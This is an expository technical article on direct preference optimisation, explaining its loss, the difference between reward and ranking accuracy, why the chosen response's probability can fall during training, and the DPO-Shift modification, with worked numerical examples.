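# The trade-off between preference accuracy and response probability in direct preference optimisation

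## What does DPO optimise, and which quantities are in tension?

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on judgements about which of two responses is better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), then the usual way to train on such judgements. RLHF fits a second network to predict the judgements, then uses that network's scores to train the language model on text the language model generates during training. DPO skips both steps and trains the language model directly on a fixed set of labelled pairs, using a loss that takes a few lines of code.

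DPO changes the probabilities a language model assigns to possible responses to a prompt. Training usually widens the gap between the better response and the worse one, but it also often makes the better response less likely than it was before. Modifications that limit this drop often reduce preference accuracy. Whether this trade-off is inherent to DPO depends on what the loss includes.

### From a preference pair to a loss

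DPO starts from a model that has already gone through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers raise the probability that a pre-trained model gives to example responses. They then assemble preference pairs, each made up of a prompt x, a chosen response y_w (w for winner) and a rejected response y_l (l for loser). A human annotator or another language model decides which response is preferred. DPO trains one copy of the fine-tuned model, the policy π, and keeps another copy frozen as the reference model π_ref. When Rafailov and colleagues had no fine-tuned model to start from, they made one by fine-tuning on the chosen responses, so a reference model may already have been trained to imitate them.

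To connect labels with probabilities, the derivation borrows a model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Suppose every response has a hidden score r(x, y), its reward. The Bradley–Terry model then gives the chance that an annotator prefers y_w to y_l as

P(y_w preferred) = σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

When the two responses have equal rewards, annotators pick y_w half the time. When the reward for y_w is higher by ln 2, they pick it two times out of three. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change the probability that they pick y_w.

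RLHF estimates r from the labels and then looks for the policy that maximises

(average reward of the policy's responses) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model. It is the average of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) over responses drawn from the policy, and it is zero only when the two models assign the same probability to every response. The constant β sets how strongly the objective penalises this divergence. Rafailov and colleagues include the penalty because a learned reward is accurate only on text similar to the data used to fit it, and because a policy without the penalty may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

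This maximisation has an exact solution, which researchers knew before DPO. For each prompt, the best policy takes the reference probabilities and multiplies each by an exponential of the reward:

π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x).

Z(x), the partition function, is the sum of the numerators over every possible response, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. For a language model the number of possible responses is astronomical, so even an estimate of that sum is expensive. Rafailov and colleagues got round it by running the formula backwards. Solving for the reward gives

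r(x, y) = β log( π_r(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x),

and the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Z(x) depends on the prompt and not on the response, so it cancels. Substituting the policy in training for the unknown optimum π_r, and taking the negative log-likelihood of the observed label, yields the DPO loss for one pair:

L = −log σ( β log( π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β log( π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) ).

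Training minimises the average of L over all pairs. The reference model comes from the KL penalty and remains in the two denominators of L.

The cancellation is harmless as far as the reward is concerned. Rafailov and colleagues prove that two reward functions that differ only by an amount fixed for each prompt imply the same preferences and the same best policy. But Z(x) was the only term that included responses outside the pair, so the loss now depends only on the ratio of the probabilities of the two responses in the pair.

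DPO is now an ordinary part of building a model. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) calls it the de facto standard for preference training on fixed datasets, and *WildTrace* (2026) lists it with SFT and reinforcement learning as one of three key parts of post-training. Developers use it at different stages. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning; *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) stops after DPO; and *Apertus 1.5* (2026) puts DPO after reinforcement learning. The preference pairs also no longer always come from annotators. For their reasoning model, the Olmo developers took each chosen response from a Qwen 3 model with 32 billion parameters and each rejected one from a version with 0.6 billion. Further fine-tuning on the larger model's responses alone had made their own model worse, but training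 on the pairs improved it.

### Three margins

The loss is easier to read after some regrouping, which Yuan and colleagues also use. It needs three quantities:

- policy margin = log π(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x)
- reference margin = log π_ref(y_w|x) − log π_ref(y_l|x)
- reward margin = β · (policy margin − reference margin)

The loss is then −log σ(reward margin), which falls as the reward margin grows. It is called a reward margin because the derivation uses β log(π/π_ref) in place of a response's reward.

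The reference margin is constant for any given pair, so only the policy margin changes during training. DPO scores the policy margin against that constant. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) computed the reference log-probabilities once, before the first update, and kept no reference model afterwards.

These numbers cannot be compared directly across papers. In the standard loss, a response's log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. Some recent recipes divide each response's log-ratio by its length, which shrinks the margins and requires a larger β. The DPO code in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses whole-sequence log-probabilities and a default β of 0.1, while the Apertus developers set β to 25 in a length-normalised run. This 250-fold difference does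 not mean that the Apertus policy was bound proportionally more tightly to its reference model.

### Two meanings of "accuracy"

Reward accuracy is the share of pairs whose reward margin is positive. It measures change from the reference model, but the textbook's code logs it as "pair accuracy", which a reader could easily mistake for how often the model prefers the chosen response. When the policy starts as an exact copy of the reference model, every reward margin is zero, so reward accuracy starts at 0% however good the model is. A later figure of 80% would mean that training had raised the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one in four out of five pairs, whether or not the chosen response had become the more probable of the two.

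Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs in which the policy itself gives the chosen response the higher probability, that is, in which the policy margin is positive. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, distinguish it from reward accuracy and consider it more important in practice, because developers ultimately sample text from π and not from the ratio π/π_ref. That seems right, although they do not propose it as a measure of quality, since a model could classify every pair correctly and still write badly. Raw ranking accuracy can also come out too low, because each extra token lowers a response's probability and chosen responses tend to be longer. Dividing the log-probability by length corrects for this, but nobody knows how to sample from the distribution that results. Chen and colleagues report both versions.

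A pair counts towards reward accuracy when the policy margin exceeds the reference margin, and towards ranking accuracy when the policy margin exceeds zero. If the reference model favours the rejected response, its margin is negative, and the policy margin can exceed it while the policy still favours the rejected response. If the reference model favours the chosen response, the policy margin can fall below the reference margin, which counts as an error in reward accuracy, but stay above zero, so that the pair is still ranked correctly. According to Yuan and colleagues, the paper that introduced SimPO, a loss with no reference term, found that the ordering by reward and the ordering by probability agree only about half the time after DPO training.

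Neither accuracy depends on the level of the chosen response's probability, π(y_w|x). Researchers usually report this probability as a logarithm, because a response of several hundred tokens has a very small probability under any model. A fall in it during preference training is called likelihood displacement. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) treat the fall of both responses' probabilities towards zero as a known empirical phenomenon.

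All of these measures concern responses written beforehand. Win rate instead measures how often a judge, human or machine, prefers a model's generated answers to those from another source, such as another model or a human writer. Rafailov and colleagues based much of their case for DPO on win rates. With GPT-4 as judge, DPO's summaries of Reddit posts beat the reference summaries about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF.

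### An example with three responses

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses: the chosen one, the rejected one and a third that appears in no pair. The reference model gives them probabilities 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, and β is 1. The table compares three policies that training might produce. It rounds policy Q's first two probabilities, which are 1/6 and 1/3.

| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Other | Policy margin | Reward margin | Loss | KL from reference |
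|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 | −1.39 | 0 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Policy P | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.85 | −0.69 | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Policy Q | 0.167 | 0.333 | 0.50 | −0.69 | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.02 |
| Policy R | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 1.79 | 0.15 | 0.19 |

The rejected response is four times as likely as the chosen one under the reference model, and twice as likely under both P and Q. P and Q therefore have the same reward margin, log 4 − log 2 = log 2, and the same loss. But P halves the chosen response's probability and moves the freed probability to the third response, while Q raises the chosen response's probability by two thirds by taking probability from the rejected response. Any policy that makes the rejected response exactly twice as likely as the chosen one has this same loss, and its probability for the chosen response can be anywhere from just above zero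 to one third.

By the closed-form solution above, P is the exact optimum for a reward function that scores the third response higher than either member of the pair. That reward function is consistent with the label, because no annotator compared the third response with anything. P's KL divergence from the reference model is much larger than Q's, and larger even than R's. But the DPO loss contains only the log-ratios of the two labelled responses, not the full divergence.

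Policies P and Q are both correct by reward accuracy but wrong by ranking accuracy. Policy R ranks the pair correctly, which required a reward margin above log 4, the size of the reference model's initial preference for the wrong answer.

In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call the region where P and Q lie, with a policy margin above the reference margin but below zero, the "undesirable solution space". They argue that DPO is equivalent to RLHF only if the best RLHF policy prefers the chosen response, and that the derivation of DPO assumes this without saying so. But the algebra holds whichever response the best policy prefers. The mistake is to expect that the chosen response must end up more probable than the rejected one, and this expectation fails for RLHF too, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. In their formula, the policy margin of the RLHF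 optimum equals the reference margin plus the reward gap divided by β. Suppose annotators favour the chosen response two times out of three, so that the reward gap is log 2. With a reference margin of −log 4 and β at 1, the optimal policy margin is −log 4 + log 2 = −log 2, exactly the margin of P and Q, so the rejected response remains more probable. Lowering β to 0.1 raises the optimal margin to 8 log 2, which makes the chosen response far more probable, but only because the penalty for moving away from the reference model is ten times smaller.

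Discussions of "accuracy" in DPO can easily conflate two trade-offs. The first, between reward accuracy and chosen probability, appears when comparing P with Q, and concerns whether the chosen response becomes more or less likely when DPO widens the margin. The reference margin cannot determine this, since it is the same for both policies. The second, between ranking accuracy and closeness to the reference model, appears when comparing Q with R, and concerns how far a policy must move from the reference model before it prefers the right answer. The reference margin sets that distance. A policy can succeed on one and fail on the other. Q raises the chosen probability but still ranks the pair wrongly, while a policy with probabilities 0.06, 0.04 and 0.90 would rank it correctly and match R's loss exactly, but leave the chosen response less likely than it was before training.

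## Why can the chosen response lose probability while accuracy rises?

Policies P and Q in the three-response example had the same DPO loss, but P lowered the chosen response's probability and Q raised it. So we can't predict from the loss alone which of them a training run will produce, because that also depends on how each update changes the model's parameters. A language model uses the same parameters for every response, so an update that makes the rejected response less likely will usually change the probability of the chosen one too.

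### One training step

Let s_w and s_l be the gradients of log π(y_w|x) and log π(y_l|x). A gradient has one entry per model parameter: the rate at which the log-probability changes with that parameter. Write M for the reward margin, so that the loss for one pair is −log σ(M). Its derivative with respect to M is −σ(−M). The reference margin inside M is a constant, so the gradient of M is β(s_w − s_l), and the chain rule gives

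gradient of the loss = −β σ(−M) · (s_w − s_l).

Gradient descent with learning rate η moves the parameters the opposite way, by

k · (s_w − s_l), where k = η β σ(−M).

The factor k is always positive. When the step is small, any log-probability changes by roughly the inner product of its own gradient with the step. (An inner product multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results.) Hence

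- change in log π(y_w|x) ≈ k · ( |s_w|² − s_w·s_l )
- change in log π(y_l|x) ≈ k · ( s_w·s_l − |s_l|² )
- change in the policy margin ≈ k · |s_w − s_l|²

A squared size is never negative, so a small step on one pair widens its margin unless the two gradients are identical. If the pair started with a reward margin of zero, a single step is enough for it to count as correct in reward accuracy. The chosen response has no such guarantee. Its log-probability falls whenever

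s_w·s_l > |s_w|².

Dividing both sides by |s_w| · |s_l| shows that the chosen response loses probability when the cosine of the angle between the gradients exceeds |s_w| / |s_l|. The cosine is 1 when the gradients point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Since it is never above 1, the chosen response can lose probability only if the rejected response has the larger gradient, however similar the two responses are.

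Suppose |s_w| is 1, |s_l| is 1.5 and the cosine between the two vectors is 0.9, so their inner product is 1.35. Per unit of k, the chosen log-probability changes by 1 − 1.35 = −0.35 and the rejected one by 1.35 − 2.25 = −0.90, so the margin grows by 0.55. The table compares this case with three others.

| Size of s_w | Size of s_l | Cosine | Chosen | Rejected | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.9 | −0.35 | −0.90 | +0.55 |
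| 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | +0.25 | −1.50 | +1.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | +0.10 | −0.10 | +0.20 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 0.9 | +0.90 | +0.35 | +0.55 |

Lowering the cosine to 0.5 stops the chosen response from losing probability and makes the margin grow three times as fast. Swapping the two sizes makes both responses more likely without changing the gain in margin.

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, derived these equations for DPO and extended them to other margin-based losses. They call the dependence of each response on the other's gradient "gradient entanglement". They trained two models on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with human judgements of their summaries. The chosen and rejected log-probabilities both fell for Llama-3 8B, and both rose for Mistral 7B, mostly towards the end of training. Joint falls are the more familiar pattern, and Pipano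 and colleagues list eleven papers that report them. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the rejected gradient often being larger than the chosen one.

The rejected response is likely to have a larger gradient than the chosen one. A language model computes a score, or logit, for each possible next token, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Measured in logits, the gradient of a token's log-probability has the entry 1 − p for that token, where p is its probability, and minus each other token's probability in the remaining entries. The gradient is therefore small for a token that already has high probability and large for an unlikely one. As DPO lowers the rejected response's probability, that response's gradient tends to grow, which makes it easier to meet the condition for the chosen response to lose probability. A response's gradient is also a sum over its tokens,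 so long rejected responses tend to have large gradients. *ACPO* (2026), a study of models that process both images and text, reports that the chosen response's reward under standard DPO rises briefly and then declines after step 1000. A growing rejected gradient is one possible explanation for this reversal.

The equations hold for small steps of plain gradient descent on one pair. Real runs process pairs in batches, often with an optimiser such as AdamW that rescales each parameter's update separately, so the equations are better for explaining a tendency than for predicting a particular run.

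### What the reference model can and cannot change

The reference model affects the step only through k, which appears inside σ(−M). For a single pair, it therefore changes only the length of the step, and all three changes above scale with that length. For given policy parameters, no choice of reference model can turn a fall in the chosen probability into a rise.

The reference model can still affect where a run ends. With very small steps, training on one pair follows the same path through parameter space whatever the reference margin is, and the margin changes only the speed. The chosen probability may rise along one stretch of that path and fall along another, so the result after a fixed number of steps can depend on the reference model. Choosing a different reference model usually also means starting the policy from a different checkpoint. That changes s_w and s_l, but it would do so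 even if the loss had no reference term.

The reference model has more influence over a batch, because it changes how much each pair counts. Reward margins usually start at zero, so every pair starts with a weight of σ(0) = 1/2, as *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) notes in its derivation of the gradient. A pair's weight then shrinks as its margin grows. Without the reference term, the weights would differ between pairs from the start. With β at 1, a pair would have a weight of 0.8 if the policy made the rejected response four times as likely as the chosen one, and 0.2 if it made the chosen response four times as likely.

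Dropping the reference term can reverse the outcome for a particular response. Suppose pair A is the worked case above, where a step on A alone lowers its chosen response by 0.35, and a step on another pair, B, raises A's chosen response by 0.5. With equal weights of 1/2, the total change is +0.075, so A's chosen response gains. If the policy starts out ranking A wrongly and B correctly, dropping the reference term changes the total to 0.8 × (−0.35) + 0.2 × 0.5 = −0.18, and the response loses. If it starts out ranking B wrongly and A correctly, the total becomes +0.33. The reference term can therefore help or hurt the chosen response, depending on which pairs the policy already ranks correctly and how the pairs interact.

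In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) prove that, for datasets of one-token responses, the change in a chosen response's probability is a sum of one term for its own pair and one for every other pair. The reference model affects only the weights on these terms. Another pair can lower the probability if its rejected response is that same token, but it can also do so when the two pairs don't contradict each other.

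Giving every pair the same starting weight may itself cause problems. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), another study of models that take images, attributes much of the damage to "easy negatives", rejected responses whose gradient stays large although the loss on their pair is already small. DPO's weight depends on the margin relative to the reference model, so a rejected response that was already very unlikely before training still starts with a weight of 1/2.

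### Which tokens cause the overlap?

Since the reference model does not set the sign, the explanation has to come from the two gradients. Yuan and colleagues analysed these token by token, starting with responses of one token each. They held every layer of the network fixed except the last, and assumed that the model spreads its probability evenly over M tokens. The hidden state h, the vector from which the last layer computes its logits, is then the same for both responses. The inner product of the gradients is −|h|²/M, which is negative, so the step must raise the probability of the chosen token and lower that of the rejected one.

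The chosen response can lose probability on the tokens after the point where it differs from the rejected one. Suppose the two answers are "It has a positive sentiment based on my judgement" and "It has a negative sentiment based on my judgement". Before the differing word, the gradients from the two answers are identical, so they cancel. At that word, the chosen token gains probability. The later tokens are the same in both answers, but training encourages them in the chosen answer and discourages them in the rejected one.

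In a small example with only two possible next tokens, the model gives the shared next word a probability of 0.9 after "positive" and 0.7 after "negative". The gradients with respect to the logits are (0.1, −0.1) and (0.3, −0.3), which point in the same direction, but the rejected one is three times as large. The coupling equation gives 0.02 − 0.06 = −0.04, so the shared word becomes less likely in the chosen response. Each further shared word can add another such loss, and over a long enough ending these losses outweigh the gain at the differing word.

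This argument assumes that the shared ending is more likely after the chosen word than after the rejected one. If the two probabilities are swapped, the same calculation gives +0.12. The argument also assumes that the logits in the two contexts move together, which is only partly true in a real network.

Yuan and colleagues tested the idea by training GPT-2 small, an early and very small language model, to label the sentiment of tweets. They varied only the format of the answer, which was one word ("Positive"), two words ("Positive sentiment"), or the two words followed by "based on my judgement". The chosen response gained probability only in the one-word format. It lost some in the two-word format and more in the longest one. The cosine between the gradients of the chosen and rejected responses was negative for one-word answers during most of training, and it increased with the length of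 the shared ending. The gradients for the tokens "positive" and "negative" opposed each other, while those for some of the shared words were almost parallel.

In the runs with endings, the probability of the chosen response fell even though the coupling condition did not hold. The paper suggests that the small-step approximation was too loose. Interactions between pairs may also have contributed. In this dataset, the chosen answer for a positive tweet is the rejected answer for a negative one, so training on one kind of pair constantly works against training on the other. An inner product computed within one pair does not measure that effect.

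### Embedding geometry and the CHES score

By mid-2024, the fall in the chosen response's probability was well known, and people had offered several explanations. Razin and colleagues review them: small differences between the two responses, too many training examples for the model's capacity, and the supervised fine-tuning that usually precedes DPO. To test whether any of these was necessary for the fall, they trained each model on a single prompt with one-token responses.

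The prompts came from Persona, a dataset of statements that a model agrees or disagrees with. The team fine-tuned OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B on the preferred tokens, then ran DPO on a single randomly chosen prompt, repeating this for ten prompts. The table gives the largest drop in the chosen token's probability during training, averaged over the ten runs.

| Model | Chosen over rejected | Chosen probability | Notable tokens that gained |
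|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | other spellings of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "No" after a space, "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | other spellings of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | other spellings of "no", "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | other spellings of "sure", "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

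Razin and colleagues found similar drops in models without the initial fine-tuning, and with IPO, a relative of DPO that uses a squared loss, so none of the older explanations fully explains the drops. The results also conflict with Yuan and colleagues' one-token theorem, under which the chosen token should have gained probability. But the theorem keeps the hidden state fixed, while the entire network could change in these experiments.

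Razin and colleagues analyse the hidden state as if training could adjust it directly. The model's last layer stores a vector for each token, called its unembedding, and the token's logit is the inner product of that vector with the hidden state. A DPO step moves the hidden state along W_w − W_l, the chosen token's unembedding minus the rejected one's. This also raises the logit of every other token whose unembedding points in that direction.

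Invented numbers show how a preference for "No" over "Never" can promote "Yes". Let the unembeddings be (−1, 0.2) for "No", (−2, 0) for "Never" and (1, 0) for "Yes", with a negative first coordinate for negative answers. The step direction is "No" minus "Never", or (1, 0.2), which points towards "Yes" because "Never" is the more strongly negative of the two. The logits of "No", "Never" and "Yes" change by −0.96, −2 and +1. If the three tokens start with probabilities 0.85, 0.05 and 0.10, the log-probabilities change at a rate of about −0.14, −1.18 and +1.82. The margin between "No" and "Never" grows, and so does the probability of the opposite answer. (The unembeddings also change during training, which gives the chosen token some upward push that this example leaves out.)

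For longer responses, the hidden embeddings matter too. These are the hidden states that the model computes at each position of a response. Let H_w be the sum of the hidden embeddings over the chosen response and H_l the sum over the rejected one. Razin and colleagues define the centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES score, as

CHES = H_w·H_l − |H_w|².

This score is the coupling condition with hidden embeddings in place of gradients, and a higher score predicts a larger fall in the chosen response's probability. The two are similar because, for the parameters of the last layer, the inner product of s_w and s_l is a weighted sum of inner products between hidden embeddings. The weights lie between −2 and 2 and depend on the model's predictions. Razin and colleagues found that most of the weights were positive in the models and datasets they checked, and set all of them to 1. The score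 then needs only one forward pass over the data and no gradients. However, it counts every position equally, including tokens that the model predicts with near certainty and that contribute little to the gradient.

"Unintentional Unalignment: Likelihood Displacement in Direct Preference Optimization" tested the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score on two general preference datasets, UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm. The pairs were sorted by score, and a fresh copy of each model was trained on each of five subsets, made up of 512 pairs around percentiles ranging from lowest to highest. On UltraFeedback, ranking the subsets by CHES score exactly matched ranking them by how far the probability of the chosen responses fell, and on the low-scoring subsets that probability rose. Neither the number of edits between the two responses nor the similarity of their last hidden embeddings identified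 the pairs that caused the drop.

That is strong evidence that the score picks out the right data, but some of its success may come from response length. Hidden embeddings in current models nearly always have positive inner products. For Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, more than 99% were positive. A longer rejected response therefore adds more positive terms to H_w·H_l, and high-scoring pairs did often have longer rejected responses. A length-normalised version of the score avoids this. A later experiment on refusals, in which preference training made models refuse fewer unsafe prompts, used that version.

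### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, tracked the probabilities of many responses during DPO, including paraphrases of the chosen and rejected ones, and all of them fell. Since the probabilities of all possible responses add up to one, some responses they didn't track must have become more likely.

One explanation is that the chosen response can lose probability when training pushes down a token that was already unlikely. With fixed hidden states, a step that lowers the rejected token's logit also raises each other token's logit in proportion to that token's current probability. Likely tokens get most of the increase, and some of the others lose probability when softmax makes the probabilities sum to one.

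Suppose four tokens have probabilities 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01. The most likely token appears in no preference pair, the chosen token has probability 0.20 and the rejected token has 0.01. A gradient step of size 1 against the rejected token changes the logits by +0.70, +0.20, +0.09 and −0.99. The new probabilities are about 0.803, 0.139, 0.056 and 0.002. The rejected token loses only about 0.008, but the most likely token gains 0.10, and most of that comes from the chosen token. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. They prove that the rejected token's probability always falls and that the most likely of the other tokens always gains probability. The effect is stronger when the distribution is more sharply peaked and when the rejected token is less likely initially.

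The experiments used Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters and Qwen1.5 models with up to 1.8 billion, trained on 5,000 preference pairs from either UltraFeedback or Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues. To find where the lost probability went, the researchers recorded the log-probability of the model's most likely token at each position in the chosen response. The sum of these log-probabilities rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs of DPO. For comparison, supervised fine-tuning raised the log-probability of the chosen responses themselves from −130 to −90.

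So the probability had gone to the model's most likely continuations, which need not be good ones. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this sharpening could explain why some models start to repeat phrases after preference training. The measurement is limited because it takes the top token after each prefix of the chosen response, and those tokens don't necessarily form a text that the model would generate. Eight epochs is also a long training run compared with the single epoch that Yuan and colleagues used on TL;DR.

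"Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning" also tests a way to reduce squeezing, the effect in which pushing down a rejected response moves probability to the tokens the model already rates most likely. If squeezing is worst for unlikely rejected responses, making those responses more likely before DPO should weaken it. The paper therefore applies supervised fine-tuning to both the chosen and the rejected responses before DPO, while the baseline is fine-tuned on the chosen responses only. With this change, the probabilities of the tracked responses fell more slowly during DPO, and the model's most likely tokens gained less. After four epochs of DPO, ChatGPT preferred the resulting model's answers to the baseline's 69% of the time, and Claude 60% of the time, although the baseline had been slightly better before DPO.

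The proof covers only the half of a DPO step that lowers the rejected token. Razin and colleagues show that when the other half, which raises the chosen token, is included, the chosen token can never lose probability if hidden states are fixed and responses are one token long. Lowering the rejected token adds p, the list of current probabilities, to the logits and subtracts 1 from the rejected token's own logit. Raising the chosen token subtracts p from the logits and adds 1 to the chosen token's logit. The two p terms cancel, so the full step raises the chosen logit by 1, lowers the rejected one by 1 and leaves the others unchanged. In the example above, the chosen token's probability rises from 0.20 to about 0.41.

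The squeezing effect can still matter in real training. Once two long responses have diverged, the model predicts their next tokens from different hidden states, so the upward and downward pushes no longer cancel. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge that this case is more complicated. But the cancellation in the simpler case means that squeezing can't fully explain why the chosen response loses probability.

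### Where the accounts differ

| Account | What its analysis assumes | What lowers the chosen response | Where the probability goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient entanglement | Small steps | A rejected gradient that is larger than the chosen one and points in a similar direction | Left open |
| Embedding geometry | Very small steps, with hidden embeddings that training can move freely | Similar unembeddings or hidden embeddings | For one-token responses, tokens whose unembeddings align with W_w − W_l |
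| Squeezing effect | Fixed hidden states, one-token responses and the rejected half of the step | A strong push against an already unlikely response | The most likely alternative |

Gradient entanglement is the most general of the three explanations because it assumes so little. It gives the exact condition under which a small gradient step lowers the chosen response's probability, but it does not explain why the gradients should overlap. The embedding account supplies a reason for the overlap, so the two accounts are complementary.

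Embedding geometry and squeezing make different predictions. In the Persona runs, the chosen token was often by far the most likely one at the start. Llama-3-8B, for example, gave "Yes" a probability of 0.99 before it was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No". By the squeezing argument, lowering the probability of "No" should have raised that of "Yes" even further. Instead, the probability of "Yes" fell to 0.03, and other spellings of "yes" became more likely. The embedding account explains this result much better.

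The two accounts also differ about data. Ren and Sutherland expect less harm when the model generates both responses itself, because it assigns such responses a higher probability. According to the embedding account, this helps only if the two responses are sufficiently distinct. In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, the models wrote their own training pairs, over 70% of which contained two refusals, and the chosen responses still lost probability. However, Razin and colleagues say they cannot yet characterise in general which long responses gain probability, and for these Ren and Sutherland's measurements remain the more informative evidence.

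### What the 2026 studies confirm

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) give the clearest support for the coupling condition in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*. They measured the cosine between the two gradients while training Pythia, Mistral and Qwen2.5 models with up to 7 billion parameters, and found that it was typically positive. They also rederive the two log-probability equations for a broad range of losses and show that the losses differ only in the weights they put on s_w and s_l, which DPO always weights equally. They then derive a "disentanglement band", the range of weight ratios at which the rejected response loses probability and the chosen one does not. On Pythia-2.8B, DPO frequently lowered the probability of both responses, as the equations predict when the ratio is below that range.

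Gradients for every parameter take a lot of computation, so Chen and colleagues tried using only those of the output layer. On Mistral-7B, this gave nearly the same band as the full gradients. The CHES score relies on the last layer in much the same way, so this result makes that shortcut more credible. Their remark that coupling explains the squeezing effect goes too far, because the coupling equations don't predict which other responses will gain.

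The newer evidence for squeezing itself is suggestive but less clear. In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) analyse the same fixed-feature setting as Ren and Sutherland. They track the residual, the difference between the model's probabilities and the training label, and show that training against the rejected response makes it grow fastest in the directions where the loss curves most. In a toy problem with three classes, they trained a model on one class and then trained it to lower the probability of a second. The third class also lost probability, and only the first gained.

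Their remedy, sharpness-aware minimisation, computes each gradient at slightly shifted parameters to damp that growth. They applied it to GPT-2 and Pythia-2.8B and tracked the probabilities of the chosen, rejected and most confident responses. It raised the probability of the chosen responses and stopped that of the most confident ones from growing, as one would expect if squeezing had been lowering the probability of the chosen responses. But it also made the rejected responses lose probability more slowly, so part of the benefit may come from a weaker push against them. The theory treats the two halves of the DPO step separately, so the objection of Razin and colleagues applies to it as well.

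*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes a significant part of the fall in the chosen response's probability to a few outlier tokens whose probabilities collapse. A few such tokens can lower the probability of the whole response while most of the text stays about as likely as before. With a penalty that targets low-likelihood tokens, the chosen responses in UltraFeedback kept a similar likelihood throughout DPO training.

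*GAW-PO* (2026) bases a training method on the coupling term. The method computes the inner product between each rejected token's gradient and the gradient of the chosen response, and protects the rejected tokens whose gradients align with it. It also compares the rejected tokens' gradients with the average gradient of all chosen responses in the dataset, which accounts for interactions between pairs that a single-pair analysis omits. Replacing that average with four clusters of chosen gradients raised the benchmark score only from 47.82 to 47.94, and two clusters did worse than the average.

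## How much accuracy does protecting the chosen response cost?

If the push against the rejected response drags the chosen one down with it, the obvious remedy is a weaker push. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, weaken it with one extra number. They multiply the rejected response's reward by a factor f, so that the loss for one pair becomes

L = −log σ( β log( π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − f · β log( π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) ).

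This is ordinary DPO when f is 1. At f = 0, the rejected response drops out, and training only raises the probability of the chosen one. Values in between should protect the chosen response but somewhat reduce the reward margin, which the team calls a "fundamental trade-off". Their experiments do show a loss, but it is very small when f is close to 1, and their theorem doesn't prove that the loss is unavoidable for every method.

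### One step with a weaker push

Gradient descent on this loss moves the parameters by k · (s_w − f s_l), where s_w and s_l are again the gradients of the chosen and rejected log-probabilities and k is positive. For a small step,

- change in log π(y_w|x) ≈ k · ( |s_w|² − f s_w·s_l )
- change in log π(y_l|x) ≈ k · ( s_w·s_l − f |s_l|² )
- change in the policy margin ≈ k · ( |s_w|² − (1 + f) s_w·s_l + f |s_l|² )

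The theorem in Yang and colleagues compares one such step with one DPO step from the same parameters. DPO-Shift changes the chosen log-probability by (1 − f)·u1 more than DPO does, and the margin by (1 − f)·u2 more. Leaving out positive factors,

u1 = s_w·s_l and u2 = s_w·s_l − |s_l|².

When u1 is positive, lowering f helps the chosen response. When u2 is negative, lowering f slows the growth of the margin. (The theorem's second quantity is a smoothed version of reward accuracy, which moves in the same direction as the margin.)

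In the earlier example, |s_w| = 1, |s_l| = 1.5 and the cosine between s_w and s_l is 0.9, so s_w·s_l is 1.35 and |s_l|² is 2.25. The table gives the changes per unit of k.

| f | Chosen | Rejected | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (DPO) | −0.35 | −0.90 | +0.55 |
| 0.8 | −0.08 | −0.45 | +0.37 |
| 2/3 | +0.10 | −0.15 | +0.25 |
| 0.5 | +0.33 | +0.23 | +0.10 |
| 0 | +1.00 | +1.35 | −0.35 |

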